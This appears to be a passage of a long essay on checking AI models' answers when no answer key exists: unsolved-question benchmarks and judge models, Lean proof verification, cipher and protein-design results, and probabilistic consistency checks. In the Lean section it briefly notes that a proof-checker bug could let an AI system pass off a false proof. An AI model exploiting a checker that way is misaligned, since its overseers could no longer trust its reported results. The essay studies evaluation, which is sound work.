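Forecast accuracy also depends on the model's age. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.07, GPT-4's at 0.89 and those of 119 experts at 0.87. On Vivalt's questions, the largest improvement came between GPT-5.1 and the models after it. SciPredict's strongest models date from late 2025, so its 14–26% probably understates what current models can do. Retesting with current models would not reliably measure their ability to predict, because the papers behind the questions are now old enough to be in their training data.

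## Questions nobody has solved, and how an answer to one is checked

An unsolved problem stays usable as a test for longer than a published experiment, because no text contains its answer until somebody finds one. A model that proves an open conjecture can't have memorised the proof. But the tester has no answer key, so somebody has to verify each proposed answer, and the score is only as reliable as that verification.

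Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but it is easy to check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Answers to most open questions are harder to check, and an expert may need days to find the mistake in a long argument.

### UQ: questions that Stack Exchange left unanswered

Nie, Liu and colleagues (*UQ*, 2025) built a test from Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people answer each other's questions. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 of its sites and used simple rules to narrow them to 33,916. Each question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes to suggest that people were interested in it.

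GPT-4o then attempted each question, and a second model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. It also estimated how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be right and how likely an expert was to solve the question. Nie and colleagues dropped questions where the estimate for GPT-4o exceeded 40% or the estimate for an expert exceeded 70%, which left 7,685. Human reviewers chose the final 500, though for many sites they took the questions with the most votes. Most are scientific, especially mathematical, but some ask for things like the title of a novel from a half-remembered plot.

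Nie and colleagues concede that some questions are unsolved only because nobody with the right knowledge has looked at them, which may be true of the one about the novel's title. A model with web search might settle such questions quickly, they add. Votes and views measure interest better than difficulty. The filter also favours questions that o4-mini judged GPT-4o to have answered incorrectly, so scores on UQ, like those on SimpleQA, depend partly on the weaknesses of one older model.

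### Judging answers and producing them

Experts can't read every answer from every model, so a judge model screens them first. Nie and colleagues tested such judges on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. As models got stronger, they improved faster at judging answers than at producing them. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time.

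These two figures exaggerate the gap, because a judge can only accept or reject an answer and the baseline is high. In the main comparison of judging methods, about 13% of the answers were right, so rejecting everything would have scored 87%, more than the 85% scored by the most accurate method.

A more informative measure is how much passing a check raises the chance that an answer is right. Of the answers the best method passed, 40% were right, three times the share among all the answers it checked. It also rejected three quarters of the right answers.

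For UQ itself, Nie and colleagues used a slightly less strict procedure in which o3 made three checks in turn. It inferred a question from the answer and compared it with the real one, looked for factual and logical errors, and then judged whether the answer was correct and complete. Each check ran three times, and one rejection was enough to fail the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this procedure passed 34% of right answers and, by their figures, about 11% of wrong ones. If a share *π* of all answers is right, the share of right answers among those that pass is

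0.34*π* / (0.34*π* + 0.11(1 − *π*)).

This gives about 31% when *π* is 13% and about 11% when *π* is 4%. An answer that passes the same judge is therefore much less likely to be right on harder questions, which UQ was designed to contain. Five rounds passed fewer right answers than three, and a smaller share of the answers that passed were right.

Simpler judges were also biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated each other's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model's. The three-check procedure removed most of this bias on Humanity's Last Exam. Still, the rankings varied so much between judges that each of four models came first under at least one. Nie and colleagues advise against building leaderboards from judge models alone.

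### What the experts found

Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, then checked some of the answers that had passed.

| Model | Passed screening (of 500) | Checked by experts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The 15% pass rate of the best model, o3-pro, therefore greatly overstates how many questions it solved. Even if all 29 of its unchecked answers were right, it would have solved 33 questions, or 6.6%. If they were right only as often as the checked ones, it would have solved six or seven. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so wrong answers are overrepresented among those checked. The screening also rejected most right answers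 on Humanity's Last Exam, so it may have rejected right answers to UQ questions before any expert saw them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a third as many passes as o3-pro but almost as many confirmed solutions. The screening was done by o3, which may have been biased towards o3-pro, a closely related model, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference.

Across all models, answers to 144 different questions passed. Experts checked 91 of these and confirmed ten, six of them in mathematics. Many wrong answers cited works that don't exist, which the judge missed because it did not search the web.

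Nie and colleagues put every answer on a public website, where people can review them and developers can submit new ones. The site ranks models by how many questions people confirm they have solved. The expert counts above date from 22 September 2025 and cover only models that are now old. Given the mathematics that models have settled since then, current ones would very probably solve many more.

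### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can replace the judge model. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few axioms.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct.

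The certificate follows four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such results:

- **The Lean statement must mean what mathematicians mean.** Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
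- **The code must compile.** Dozens of people reported that it did.
- **The code must prove that exact statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- **The proof must be valid.** Several kernels, by different programmers in different languages, accepted it.

People have to read the statement, which can be a lot of work even though they can skip the 17 million lines. The theorem classifying the finite simple groups, which a system from the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant ones. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the papers with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it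 did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted by their makers because of a sign error.

The kernel can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. A bug could let an AI system pass off a false proof, although Breitner has not seen one try unless someone asked it to. Under his supervision, Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that this guarantee assumes set theory is consistent, and that compiler bugs could still cause errors. A translation into a second language guards against compiler bugs.

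Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption. After these checks, the chance that a wrong proof was accepted is negligible, whereas UQ's judge accepted about one in nine wrong answers.

The check establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms but doesn't explain why. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements but does not yet prove any of them outright. The Lean files also don't record which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the proof as evidence about Claude.

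### Ciphers

An old coded letter has a check built in, since a wrong key almost always turns it into gibberish. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how much text this takes. Suppose a cipher has *K* possible keys and the coded text has *n* letters. If a share 2^(−*Dn*) of all strings of that length reads as ordinary language, the number of wrong keys that give a readable text is about

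*K* × 2^(−*Dn*).

For English, *D* is about 3.2. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. With 20 letters of text, about 20 million wrong keys would produce something readable. With 28 letters, the expected number falls below one, and with 100 letters it is about 10⁻⁷⁰. A key that turns a whole page into readable text is therefore almost certainly right, even if nobody knows how the solver found it.

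*‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It has two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer who needed to learn very little about codebreaking, got GPT-6 Astra to decode it in six hours. He then consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result.

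Codes of that period often had separate symbols for whole words or names. If a symbol occurs only once, the solver can give it any meaning that fits the sentence, so the check is weak for that word even if it is strong for the rest. The image is another source of error. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra worked from one blurry scan of a 1969 journal and transcribed the marks itself. A model that both transcribes the marks and breaks the code can read an unclear mark as whichever symbol fits its guess at the word. GPT-6 Astra has also learned a good deal about the campaigns of 1809 and could use that to write a plausible letter. To rule this out, a person should settle the transcription independently, write out the key, and apply it mechanically to every line.

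A decipherment that passes this check establishes what the writer of the letter wrote, but we need other records to tell whether the troops were where the writer said they were.

Tomokiyo said in October that since mid-September, AI had helped people crack most of the ciphers on his list. This is better evidence than any single deciphered letter, because he compiled the list without regard to what AI could solve. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. That fits Shannon's formula, under which a short text has too many readable solutions.

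### Designed proteins

Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body, and a laboratory can check a newly designed protein by making it and measuring whether it binds to its target. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented evidence of binding for all five targets tried. The company Onava tested 322 designs, of which 35, or 10.9%, bound their target. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 designs that bound one target and one that bound another, so the average success rate is a poor predictor of the rate for a new target.

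An 11% hit rate is far above chance, since early design projects had to screen tens of thousands of candidates to find binders. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares it with the higher rate of 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program, but hit rates from different experiments are hard to compare.

The 11% also depended on specialised models. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but these models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which candidates to test. Isolating GPT-6.2's contribution would require a second batch made with the same tools but with shapes from another source. In another experiment, where the models redesigned the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, 70% of 182 sequences bound. The higher rate is unsurprising, because most of each protein was already known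 to work.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a similar project at Anthropic in more detail. Two Claude models received a list of targets, a budget and a 16,000-word guide, then designed proteins for one or two days without human input on any design decision. Two laboratories made and tested the designs, receiving the sequences in shuffled order without knowing which model had produced which. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Among the designs Claude had ranked first for their target, 49% bound, so its rankings helped predict which designs would work.

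The report includes an unusually fair comparison with an open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1. In the competition, 9 of 245 designs succeeded, while 28 of Claude's 90 did. Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner when a laboratory measured both on the same plate. Here too, ten specialised programs generated the structures and others wrote the sequences. The result therefore shows that Claude can run such a project, but it is weaker evidence of how much Claude itself knows about proteins.

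Measurements can mislead as well. A sixteenth target clumped together and stuck to the sensors regardless of the design, so Shanehsazzadeh left out the 120 designs for it. Even a clean result shows only that two molecules bind under the conditions of the test. Nobody determined the structure of any bound pair, so a design counted as a success may have attached somewhere other than the site Claude designed it for. A useful drug must also be stable, be safe and bind to little besides its target, and checking these properties takes further tests.

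### Successes and the attempts behind them

One success can't establish that a model's outputs track reality, however good the check. Published successes are also a selected sample. Suppose 500 people each give a model a different cipher and it cracks 5% of them. Newspapers can then report 25 successes, and a reader who never hears of the other 475 attempts can't tell whether the success rate was 5% or 50%. Likewise, we can't calculate a success rate from OpenAI's 722 papers without knowing how many problems its models tried.

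Repeated attempts make the figures still harder to read. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, the chance of at least one correct answer is 63%. Both figures can be true of the same model. If Lean checks the answers, 63% is more useful, because the kernel rejects the wrong ones with little computation. If experts have to check them, 1% is closer to what a user would experience, because the experts would have to read through a hundred answers, nearly all of them wrong.

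A solution may also be less new than it looks. For example, some of the conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed as open were already settled. The answer to an obscure Stack Exchange question is quite likely to be in an old journal or on another website, whereas an unnoticed older proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hardly conceivable because too many people have looked for one. Finding an existing answer helps the person who asked, but the tester should count it separately, as retrieval.

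The same procedure addresses most of these difficulties. Before the test starts, the tester publishes a fixed list of problems and states which model will be tested, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets. Specialists search the literature for existing solutions, and search again once the model proposes one. The tester logs every attempt, including abandoned ones, and every message a person sends the model. The share of problems solved can then be calculated from the full list, and anyone can see how many wrong answers the model gave as well as right ones.

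Parts of this already exist. UQ has the fixed list, and its website keeps the failed answers and the prompts. Shanehsazzadeh reported every design that Claude delivered, including the failures, and released the data. The test of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra also recorded the model's failures, and a paper that reported only the nine successes would have given a very different impression of the model.

Even with a complete log, a model's success rate on open problems can't be generalized to the questions people ask every day, because problems stay open when they are hard or when nobody cared about them. A list of open problems also becomes less useful as solutions are published. Nie and colleagues plan to replace solved questions from their reserve of more than 7,000, but that reserve was screened in 2025, and much of it may be easy for current models.

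## Checking answers against each other when no outcome is available

When there is no outcome to check a model's answers against, a tester can ask it several related questions and check whether the answers can all be right together. For example, nobody will know for decades whether people will live on Mars in 2060. But if a model gives a 30% chance that they will and a 40% chance that more than a thousand will, at least one figure must be wrong. The tester asks each question in a separate conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers can adjust the next one to fit.

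### The rules, and a sure profit from breaking them

The checks come from the rules of probability. In the table, P(B given A) is the probability of B if A happens.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.6 for A, 0.55 for not A |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.35 for both |
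| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B given A, 0.3 for both |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.6 for A, when the other answers imply 0.7 |

If a model's stated probabilities break the rules of probability, anyone who can bet at them can make a sure profit. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.55 to its negation, and treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if its statement is true. A bettor who sells one of each collects $1.15. Exactly one ticket wins, so she pays out a dollar and keeps 15 cents whatever happens. If the prices added up to less than a dollar, she would buy both tickets instead. This set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules.

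Inconsistent answers also carry some guaranteed error. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.55, replacing these with 0.525 and 0.475 improves the average Brier score of the two answers by about 0.006, whether or not the event happens. This gain is small, and a better estimate of the event's probability could improve the score far more.

### Chess positions, bail and world records

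*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduced the idea of checking AI systems' answers against each other when nobody can mark them. One of its test cases was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Few people can say whether its evaluation of a position is right, but a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, as long as castling is impossible. The program rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.25, so at least one of the two ratings was clearly wrong. Searching deliberately for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

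They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but approved it when the record was worse.

The forecasting test used variants of 380 questions, most of them from an existing collection. Some asked for the men's 100-metre world record in successive years, so the predicted times should never get slower. Each inconsistency was scored from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.2 counted as strong.

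| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each check has its own measure. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between two products that should be equal, so a gap of only 0.04 reached the threshold. Some of the 58.8% is therefore due to the choice of measure.

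Randomness in the models' outputs explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase failures. When GPT-4 was prompted to write out the opposite question and answer both, strong negation failures fell to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on questions whose outcomes they already knew, which let them compare consistency with accuracy. Their main measure is the profit a trader can guarantee against a bookmaker who moves the prices as she trades. For a probability *p* of an event and *q* of its negation, it works out as

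violation = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For answers of 0.6 and 0.55, the violation is 0.023. Violations of 0.01 or more counted as failures, and answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give a violation of about 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.10, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but their violation is 0.057. This is reasonable, because the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second puts that chance at 1%.

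The other measure is the number of standard deviations between the model's answers and those of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs.

By the betting measure, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites, 56% of the paraphrase checks, 41% of the conditional checks and 24% of the conjunction checks.

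Paleka and colleagues tested several models, with and without written reasoning, and compared their consistency violations to their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Predictor of the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
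| All ten checks, betting measure | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten checks, simulation measure | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The exam is a useful baseline because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Most of the combined figures clearly outperform it, but the researchers tested few forecasters, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks. She would fail the conditional check, because her answers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both events happen, but she gives 0.5. This is one of only three checks, out of ten, that she would fail. On the news questions, those three had the highest correlations with accuracy by the betting measure, at 0.63 to 0.75. Checks that detect this kind of hedging may therefore be the most informative,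 though the pattern is less clear on the other questions.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects inconsistencies in its forecasts. For example, it gets GPT-4o mini's probabilities for an event and its negation, and adjusts them so that a bettor couldn't exploit them for a guaranteed profit. It then returns the adjusted probability of the event. The corrections made the forecasts more consistent on the checks they targeted, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. This is unsurprising, because the guaranteed gain from a correction is small.

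These checks give a score the same day, while ForecastBench can score a forecast only after the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of these checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so researchers can then test whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

### Results for 2026 models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed share and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 events on the next trading day. A program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55, that profit is 7.5 cents, because the bettor splits her dollar between two tickets.

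In one example, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to an adjacent range, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The combined probability should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two, and someone betting against the model could use the error to make about 1.1 cents per dollar. Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models had training cutoffs after the dates in question, so they may have seen the outcomes.

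When GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities in one answer, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Averaging repeated answers helped much less, because 95% of the answers were identical across five runs. The model can evidently produce consistent probabilities when the related questions are asked together.

A harder check involves a cause that the model has to infer. In one item from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each source may be careful or careless. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. In other conversations, it estimates the chance that one of the sources, a gazette, is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. With the right probabilities, the two routes agree:

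0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The other five models had larger gaps. To find out why, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. More of Gemini's inconsistency persisted across all three wordings.

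The records in each item determine the right probability, so Potash could also measure accuracy. Within every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the figure built from the parts went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable because at least one of two conflicting figures must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. When the two conflicted, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the figure built from the parts was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

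Longer reasoning did not bring more consistency. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400.

Developers can also train models to be consistent, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several experiments in which this worked. Passing the checks is weaker evidence of accuracy for a model trained this way, because the training may have had the same limited effect as the repairs to GPT-4o mini's forecasts.

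### Whether forecasts respond to evidence

A forecast should also change by the amount Bayes' rule gives when news arrives. If the news is twice as likely to appear when the event is going to happen as when it isn't, the odds should double, so a forecast of 60% should rise to 75%. News that is equally likely either way should leave the forecast unchanged.

A tester can also check forecasts against the total-probability rule before any news arrives. If there is a 50% chance of news that would raise the forecast from 60% to 75%, the absence of that news must lower it to 45%, because the two must average 60%. If a model's forecast would rise either way, its initial forecast should have been higher.

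Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared how models and the crowd on Metaculus changed their forecasts. They collected 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each event once without the news and once with it. The researchers checked whether the model's probability and the crowd's had both risen, both fallen or both stayed the same.

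The directions matched in only 21–35% of cases, while choosing up, down or no change at random would match in a third. The models also changed their forecasts too little, and ended up further from the crowd's forecasts than they had started. When Yuan and colleagues asked only which direction the news should move the forecast, if any, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. The models could therefore judge the direction better than they could express it in probabilities.

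The models did worse when they were given every news item since the question opened. In the direct version, one 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 221 cases where the crowd had not moved, and that number rose to 278 when the model had all the news.

These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Yuan and colleagues chose the article most similar to a user's comment on the question, but the crowd's forecast may have moved for a reason unrelated to that article. The models also stated their confidence in whole numbers from 1 to 10, while even a tiny change in the crowd's forecast counted as movement. This coarse scale can't fully explain the results, which were similar when the researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities and ignored changes below five points. Current large models may not do as badly.

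Changing an answer in response to news can also be a mistake. In Karkar and Chopra's example of US tariffs on China, the model's answer changed to match the headlines and was wrong.

Problems built from stated rules do not need a crowd, because the rules determine when the answer should change. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses invented words in such problems so that models cannot rely on remembered facts. A problem might state that kitylus normally have a certain property, and later that one kitylu is an exception. Nearly all of the nine models did better on updates that supported their current answer than on updates that overturned it. Several correctly labelled an update as weakening the conclusion but still kept the conclusion.

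Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but inertia would produce the same pattern. A program that always repeated its last answer would be correct after every update that supported the answer and wrong after every update that overturned it, without any preference for supporting evidence.

A model should also reach the same final probability regardless of the order in which it sees independent pieces of evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that order mattered in simulated trials. The models' probability of convicting fell sharply when weak evidence came after strong evidence.

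Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant notes to the share-price questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities significantly less consistent, and a few increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

### Why consistent answers can all be false

Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that the Australian parliament meets there, that Canberra is not the capital, and that the capital lies on the coast. All four answers are false, but they are consistent, so comparing them with each other cannot reveal the mistake.

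Probabilities can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by precisely 150%. Her probabilities obey every rule, so no set of bets guarantees a profit against her, but anyone who bets against her will almost certainly win. Her answers would also be the same whatever the companies did, so they don't track anything.

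A fully correct set of probabilities must be consistent, but an inconsistent forecaster can still be more accurate than a consistent one. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.2 and its negation 0.9, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Only the second pair adds up to 1, but if the event does not happen, the first forecaster was much more accurate. A failed consistency check proves that there is an error somewhere, but passing one rules out only the errors that would have made the answers conflict.

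### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A tester without an answer key might ask several models and trust the answer they agree on. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models agree on questions that have no true answer. One model invented a concept in a subject such as physics or law, wrote a four-option multiple-choice question about it, and marked one option as correct. Another model then answered the question in a new conversation. The study used 13 models from four developers and 8,840 questions.

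Answering models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. For half of the questions, the writing model first wrote a textbook paragraph about the concept being tested. On these questions, the rate rose to 86%, although the answering models never saw the paragraph. These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models.

The questions contain clues. For example, the marked option was often the longest in questions based on a paragraph. But in a sample of 340 questions, the researchers themselves matched the marked answer on only about 35% of the direct questions and 55% of those based on a paragraph. Leaked answers are also an unlikely explanation, because Google searches for more than 90% of the concepts found nothing relevant. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that developers train their models on much the same text, so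 the models fill gaps in similar ways. Older models such as GPT-NeoX, trained on far less text, scored close to chance.

Bayes' rule shows how much such shared habits weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose one model is right on 70% of a set of four-option questions, and a second model repeats 70% of its right answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model will repeat only about 10% of the wrong answers, and an answer they agree on is right

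0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 94%

of the time. If it repeats 54% of the wrong answers, as often as models agreed on the directly invented questions, the figure is only 75%, barely above the 70% for the first model alone.

The true figure for ordinary questions is probably in between, because models have a reason to agree about real facts that they don't have about invented ones. It will also depend on the subject, and a tester can estimate it only from questions with known answers. The same problem affects judge models that screen answers to unsolved problems, since a judge trained on similar text may find the same mistake plausible. Models from different developers are a better choice than several from one, because agreement on the directly invented questions was highest within a family. But even models from different families agreed far more often than chance in this study.

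## What good and bad results show about understanding

A model can agree with itself and with other models and still be wrong. Being right about many things it has never seen answered is a bigger achievement, and people often take it as a sign that a model understands its subject. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. The model is right across a broad sample of questions that it has not seen answered.
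2. Stored answers and shortcuts could not produce this success.
3. The best remaining explanation is an internal model of the subject, meaning that parts of the network stand for the things in the subject and for how they are related.
4. Having an internal model is at least part of understanding.

The opposite argument is that a model does not understand a subject if it gives a wrong answer that nobody who understood the subject would give.

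### How broad the success is

There is good evidence for the first premise in several narrow subjects. GPT-5's estimates of average July temperatures are typically within a few degrees for places all over the world, and GPT-6 Astra predicts the effects measured in economics trials much better than a simple average does. But it is easy to describe such a subject too broadly. GPT-5's estimates of how much each place has warmed had almost no correlation with the records, so its success with July temperatures does not extend to the climate in general.

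Tests of common sense have the same problem. Yanai Elazar, a researcher at the Allen Institute, holds that a good score on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset (Ananya, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*). For example, the questions in WinoGrande, a well-known test of common sense, only ask which noun a pronoun refers to. Elazar's rule is too strict for a test whose questions are a random sample from a list, but it is fair for common sense, since nobody has a list of everything common sense covers.

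### Whether stored answers or shortcuts could do it

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line, so the intelligence behind its replies is the programmers'. Block concluded that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent, because that also depends on how it produces the behaviour.

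The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose a conversation has 30 exchanges and the judge always has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from. The machine then needs replies for 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew the machine was impractical but thought this didn't matter to his point, which was about the concept of intelligence. It does matter when the question is about a real language model. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, so it can't be searching a list like Block's and has to work out most of its replies from far less stored information.

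The argument that a model can't store every answer works only for tests with an enormous number of possible questions. The land-or-water test on a 2-degree grid has 16,200 answers of one bit each, which fit into two kilobytes. A two-terabyte model could hold a billion copies of that list, so other evidence is needed to show that it isn't using such a list.

A program can get good results with no information about the situation it is responding to. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

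Language models have used shortcuts on real tests too. The Winograd Schema Challenge, an older relative of WinoGrande, asks what "it" refers to in a sentence. In one example, a tree has fallen through a roof, and someone has to get it "removed" or "repaired". People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can find the answer from word frequencies. Ananya reports that Elazar and colleagues changed such sentences until they made no sense, and the model RoBERTa still chose the "right" noun at least 60% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. In a separate experiment on multiplication, models sometimes gave the right product after completely wrong intermediate steps.

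Those models are old, but *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar weakness in eleven leading models. When the researchers slightly altered well-known logic puzzles, all eleven sometimes repeated the reasoning for the original version.

A tester can rule out a particular shortcut by adding questions on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer, but can't rule out every shortcut this way because nobody can list them all. Mathematical proof is an exception, because a shortcut that reliably led to proofs the Lean proof checker accepts would be a good way of proving theorems.

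### Finding the way through Manhattan without a good map

Even when stored answers and simple shortcuts can't explain a model's success, the model may not contain anything like a map of its subject. Vafa and colleagues tested for such a map in networks they trained from scratch on a subject whose true map is known.

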